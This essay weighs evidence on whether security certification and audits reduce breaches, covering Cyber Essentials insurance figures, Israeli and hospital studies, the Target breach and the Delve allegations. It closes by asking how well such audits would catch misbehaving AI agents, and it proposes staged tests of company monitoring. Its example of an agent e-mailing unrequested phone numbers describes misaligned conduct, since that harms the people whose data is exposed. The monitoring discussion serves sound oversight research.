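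This assumes that the company wouldn't have improved its logging anyway, which is hard to know. Certification can also encourage bad habits. If a control requires analysts to close every alert within one working day, the auditor will see how quickly they closed each alert but not how carefully they read the evidence. An overloaded team could meet the deadline every day by dismissing any alert that looked familiar.

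Under SOC 2, management chooses the controls, so a company could avoid some of this by choosing a better one. For example, it could commit to running 30 harmless simulations of agent misbehavior every quarter, half of them subtle, and recording how many its staff stopped in time. The auditor would then check whether the exercises took place and the records were accurate.

Agreed-upon procedures, the alternative that Sensiba sells, might suit this even better. An accountant carries out steps that the parties have agreed on and reports what happened, without giving an overall opinion. The steps could include staging the 30 cases and counting the alerts. Customers would get a number they could compare between vendors, but a vendor that had stopped only two of its 15 subtle cases would have little reason to take part unless its customers insisted.

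## Whether certified organizations are breached less often

Even without proof that certification helps catch misbehaving agents, a certificate could be worth having if certified companies suffer fewer breaches. This could be because the certification process makes companies safer, or because safer companies are more likely to apply. A customer choosing a supplier benefits either way. But a company deciding whether to pay for a certificate, or a government deciding whether to require one, needs to know whether the process itself reduces breaches.

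### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

The most impressive figure in favor of certification comes from Cyber Essentials, a scheme the British government launched in 2014. It covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. At the basic level, a company assesses itself and an outside body checks its answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent tests.

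*A decade of Cyber Essentials*, by Anne W of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reports that certified organizations are 92 percent less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than uncertified ones. The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies certification. A government campaign has since cited the same percentage as "proving it works", in East Midlands Growth Hub's *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on Cyber Criminals*.

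The figure of 92 percent fewer insurance claims doesn't prove that certified organizations are breached less often. Neither page gives the number of claims, so the figure could mean 8 claims against 100 or 1 against 12. An earlier figure of 80 percent, from 2022, at least compared organizations with the same insurance policy. But certified organizations get that policy free, while the others presumably bought it, perhaps because they felt at risk. Some certified organizations also have a larger policy elsewhere and might claim on that one instead.

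An alternative explanation is that careful companies seek certificates and would have made few claims anyway. This could account for much of the difference, but it is harder to see how it could account for all of it. Suppose the certificate has no effect, every certified company is careful, and every other company is careless. Careless companies would then have to be 12.5 times as likely to claim as careful ones (1 ÷ 0.08) to produce a gap of 92 percent. If some certified companies were careless or some uncertified ones careful, the difference would have to be even larger.

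There is also a plausible mechanism. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, cites an earlier analysis of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. The five controls mitigated 99 percent of them, and without the controls none were mitigated. So the controls probably do prevent many simple attacks. How much the certificate adds is less clear, because most certified organizations thought they would have adopted the controls without it. (Pye Tait Consulting suspects that some of them were overconfident.)

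The evaluation can't show whether certified organizations are breached less often. It surveyed 606 organizations that held or had held the certificate and 516 that never had, but it mostly collected opinions. It didn't measure how many attacks succeeded, partly because attacks can be rare and companies may not disclose them. Among certified organizations, 91 percent said the scheme had made them more confident that they were protected against common attacks, but organizations that had never held a certificate were about as confident in their security as the certified ones.

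### Why a simple comparison misleads

Carefulness makes certificates look more effective than they are, but other differences between companies, such as size, make them look less effective. The table combines Pye Tait Consulting's figures on who gets certified with breach rates from the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*.

| Staff | Share of certified organizations | Share of all businesses | Businesses reporting a breach or attack in a year |
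|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 35% | 95% | 42% |
| 10 to 49 | 34% | 4% | 46% |
| 50 to 249 | 20% | 1% | 65% |
| 250 or more | 11% | Under 1% | 69% |

If the certificate had no effect at all, the expected rate among certified organizations would be

0.35 × 42 + 0.34 × 46 + 0.20 × 65 + 0.11 × 69 = 51 percent,

compared with about 42 percent for businesses in general. The certificate would have to prevent about a sixth of breaches in every size group just to make the two rates equal.

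Companies also tighten their security after an attack. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) interviewed the same organizations more than once. Among those that had suffered a harmful incident by the first interview, the rate of gaining all five Cyber Essentials controls was 2.5 times the rate of losing them, compared with 1.1 times among those with no incident.

Organizations that reported a harmful incident at the first interview were also more likely to report one at the second (57 percent, compared with 16 percent of those that had reported none). Many organizations that adopt the controls were therefore already likely to be hit again, which makes the controls look useless or even harmful. This may distort comparisons of certificates less than comparisons of controls, because organizations' claims to follow a recognized standard changed at similar rates whether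 or not they had suffered an incident.

A company with better monitoring finds more of its breaches. If two companies each suffer ten intrusions, and the certified one notices eight while the other notices three, the certified company will appear to have the worse record. NCC Group points out in *News reaction UK Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/2026 shows persistent risk* that the government's breach figures include only incidents that organizations could identify and were willing to report.

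### Studies with better designs

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, shows how much the method can matter. They analyzed an official survey of Israeli companies, using only the 993 that knew about a 2017 government security directive. Companies reported whether they had six basic controls, such as two-factor login, up-to-date software and encryption, and whether they had handled an attack in the past 12 months.

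In an ordinary regression that adjusted for size, industry and internet use, companies with all six controls were 9.5 percentage points more likely to report an incident. The researchers then used an instrumental variable, a factor that makes companies more likely to have the controls but affects incidents in no other way. Their instrument was whether a company said it had fully implemented the directive, which came out well before the incidents in the survey.

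After the same adjustments, companies that had implemented the directive were 15.4 points more likely to have all six controls. The published results imply that they were also about 5.8 points less likely to report an incident. If the extra controls explain the whole difference, their effect is

−5.8 ÷ 15.4 = −0.38,

or a fall of 38 percentage points. For the companies most at risk, this would take the chance of an incident from 80 percent to 42 percent.

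The estimate is very uncertain. Its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 81 points to a rise of 5. The method also depends on the assumption that implementing the directive affected incidents only through the controls, which is hard to accept in full. Gandal and colleagues treat implementation as a sign that a company is vigilant, and a vigilant company probably also trains its staff better and fixes problems faster. The calculation attributes the effects of these practices to the six controls. Gandal and colleagues also note that some companies may have implemented the directive because of an incident, which would make the controls look less effective than they are.

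This is reasonable evidence that basic controls help. But the companies reported their own controls and no auditor checked them, so the evidence can't show what a certificate would add.

Studies of American hospitals come closer. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) looked at hospitals that attest to making "meaningful use" of electronic health records, which includes protecting patients' data. It matched them with similar hospitals and compared how each group's breaches changed over time. To use invented figures, if the share of attesting hospitals with a breach fell from 10 to 7 percent while the share of similar hospitals fell from 9 to 8 percent, the estimated effect would be a fall of two percentage points, not three, because the attesting hospitals' share would probably have fallen by one point anyway.

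This method removes the influence of lasting differences such as size, but it can't separate the effect of attestation from that of a new security chief who arrived in the same year and fixed the hospital's systems. Kwon and Johnson found that the effect depended on the type of breach and how much time had passed, and found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders.

Another study followed more than 5,000 hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and found that using more security systems did not lead to fewer breaches overall, according to Mendoza College of Business' *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows*. Hospitals that adopted practices only symbolically did not use their systems effectively to prevent breaches, and even the others took time to benefit.

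*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), an earlier study of 243 hospitals, found that among those with mature security operations, a breach harmed compliance, but compliance did not affect actual security. Gandal and colleagues also cite research in which hospitals that invested in security before any breach were less likely to have one later. Both results can hold if the effect of security spending depends on when and why a hospital spends the money.

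The best evidence that an auditor's opinion contains useful information comes from financial audits. Westland (2018), in *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches*, studied reports that American companies must file under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a financial reporting law, including assessments of internal controls under Section 404. Every credit card breach in the data coincided with a negative assessment, but only about a third of breaches by insiders did. Westland projects that a negative assessment goes with about 8.5 percent more breaches, which is a small difference for a customer choosing between suppliers. Some assessments may also have been negative because the assessor knew about a breach.

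Evidence on ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, is thinner. Gandal and colleagues describe a study of Norwegian electricity grid operators that found mixed effects on technical security. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 53 organizations that held ISO/IEC 27001 certification but not Cyber Essentials, and 42 percent said they met only some of the five basic controls in Cyber Essentials. An organization can apparently have a certified process for managing security risks and still lack some basic protections.

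### The Target breach of 2013

In September 2013, an outside assessor found that Target, one of the largest American retailers, complied with the payment card industry's security standard, which card companies require stores to meet if they accept their cards. Target had also recently installed FireEye, a well-regarded system for detecting malicious software. The timeline comes from the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014).

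| Date | Attackers | Target |
|---|---|---|
| September | Steal a contractor's login around this time | Passes its assessment |
| November 12 | Enter Target's network | |
| November 15–28 | Test card-stealing software on a few tills | Antivirus software flags a server around November 28 |
| November 30 | Finish infecting most tills and install software to send the data out | FireEye raises an urgent alert about the same server |
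| December 2–3 | Update that software twice and begin sending data out | FireEye raises more alerts |
| December 12 | | Learns of the breach from the Justice Department |
| December 15 | Lose their access | Removes most of the malicious software |

The attackers took the details of 40 million payment cards and the names, addresses and other personal information of up to 70 million customers. The first FireEye alert came two days before the attackers began extracting the data. Schneier's *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* quotes a press account that makes the same point and adds that Target's staff found the alerts in the logs only when they went back to investigate.

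Target recorded the activity and flagged it, but nobody acted. FireEye could have deleted the malware automatically if Target had allowed it to, and *Breaking the Target* (2017) reports that administrators had switched off some of the prevention functions. The alert carried only the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate Commerce Committee suggests that staff might have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often.

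The certificate may have been accurate. The assessor had examined the part of the network that handled card data. The attackers came in with the login of a refrigeration contractor, which Target had given remote access for billing and project management. The card standard required two-factor login for remote access to the payment network, but the billing system was not technically part of that network. Target apparently hadn't isolated the two well enough, so an intruder could enter through a system outside the assessment's scope and reach the systems it covered. A SOC 2 report that leaves out a company's research environment carries the same risk. Target's assessment also took place in September, so it couldn't test how analysts would respond to an alert in November.

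The committee's staff worked from press reports and expert analyses before Target had finished its own investigation, so parts of the attackers' route are uncertain. The case is also a poor guide to how often certified companies are breached, because a retailer whose controls stopped the same attack would not have appeared in a Senate report.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditor, and the customers who rely on the result have no say in either. An auditor who asks for more evidence creates more work for the client, who can switch to a less demanding auditor the next year.

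Accounting firms have reasons to resist this pressure, since they can lose their reputation or their license over a bad audit, but only if someone discovers it. If a company's monitoring misses its agents' misbehavior, there may be no visible failure to make anyone question the auditor's work.

Assessors can also become advisers. Cyber Essentials has more than 340 certification bodies, and they often help applicants prepare. A security manager at Cafcass, the English family courts' advisory service, told Pye Tait Consulting that "having that close relationship with the assessor is key to being successful". The assessor's advice probably did improve Cafcass's security, because it identified gaps that Cafcass then fixed. But an assessor who has spent months helping a client to pass will find it harder to fail them.

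In March 2026, Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar examinations, faced much more serious allegations. An anonymous whistleblower alleged that audit conclusions existed before the periods they covered had ended, and that reports marked controls as effective even though evidence for access reviews, logging or incident response tests was missing. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that, if this is accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect real testing. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* adds allegations of identical reports, fabricated evidence and the use of unaccredited overseas firms, and says several customers announced they were moving to competitors.

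Delve denies the claims. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that Delve is an automation platform and does not conduct audits or issue reports. It says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that what the whistleblower called pre-filled evidence was standard templates.

Similar wording across reports is weak evidence of fraud, because auditors commonly reuse text and many small software companies have nearly the same controls. A conclusion written before the audit period ended would be much stronger evidence, since nobody can test in March whether a control worked until June. Even if Delve's account of its role is correct, a customer would still need to know whether the auditor had tested anything.

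A customer can check some of this in the Type II report, which should name the auditor, give the period covered and describe each test in enough detail that the customer can see how to repeat it. Customers could reduce the underlying conflict of interest by choosing the auditor themselves, or by paying a different firm to repeat a few tests from a random selection of finished reports. Either would cost them money they don't spend now.

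### What carries over to AI agents

None of these studies measures whether certified companies notice misbehavior by their AI agents sooner. Most concern attackers. Gandal and colleagues counted an incident only if somebody had acted maliciously, so their data would not include an AI sales agent that e-mails unrequested phone numbers.

The benefits of basic controls probably carry over least to AI agents. Firewalls and security updates keep outsiders from getting in, but a company's own agent is already inside. Of the five Cyber Essentials controls, limits on user accounts would help most, because they restrict what an agent can reach. Malicious insiders are a closer comparison, and hospital attestation had no link to breaches by them. That is discouraging, although a careless agent differs from a malicious employee.

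The organizational failures seem likely to carry over better to agents, since they depend more on the company than on who or what is misbehaving. An unread alert is useless whether it concerns a thief or an agent, and a company can adopt agent monitoring as symbolically as some hospitals adopted security systems. Certificates may also go out of date faster for agents. *sec-certs* (2023), a study of certified security products, lists as a common complaint that a certificate is valid only for a fixed configuration. An agent's configuration changes whenever its operator switches models or rewrites its instructions.

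Selection effects could be strong for AI certification too. According to NCC Group, only about a quarter of British organizations using, adopting or considering AI have security practices to manage its risks. The first companies to get an AI certificate will probably be unusually careful. They may also report more misbehavior than others, simply because they read more transcripts.

A better study would stage the misbehavior, so that researchers know how much there was to find. A certification body with more applicants than it can handle could choose at random which ones to certify first, then have outsiders stage the same harmless cases at both groups before the second group begins certification. The new joint certification from the AICPA and AIUC would suit this kind of study.

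The study would need only about 290 subtle cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 30 percent from one of 20 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. At 15 cases per company, that is about 20 companies in each group. In practice it would need more companies, because a company that misses one subtle case is likely to miss others like it.
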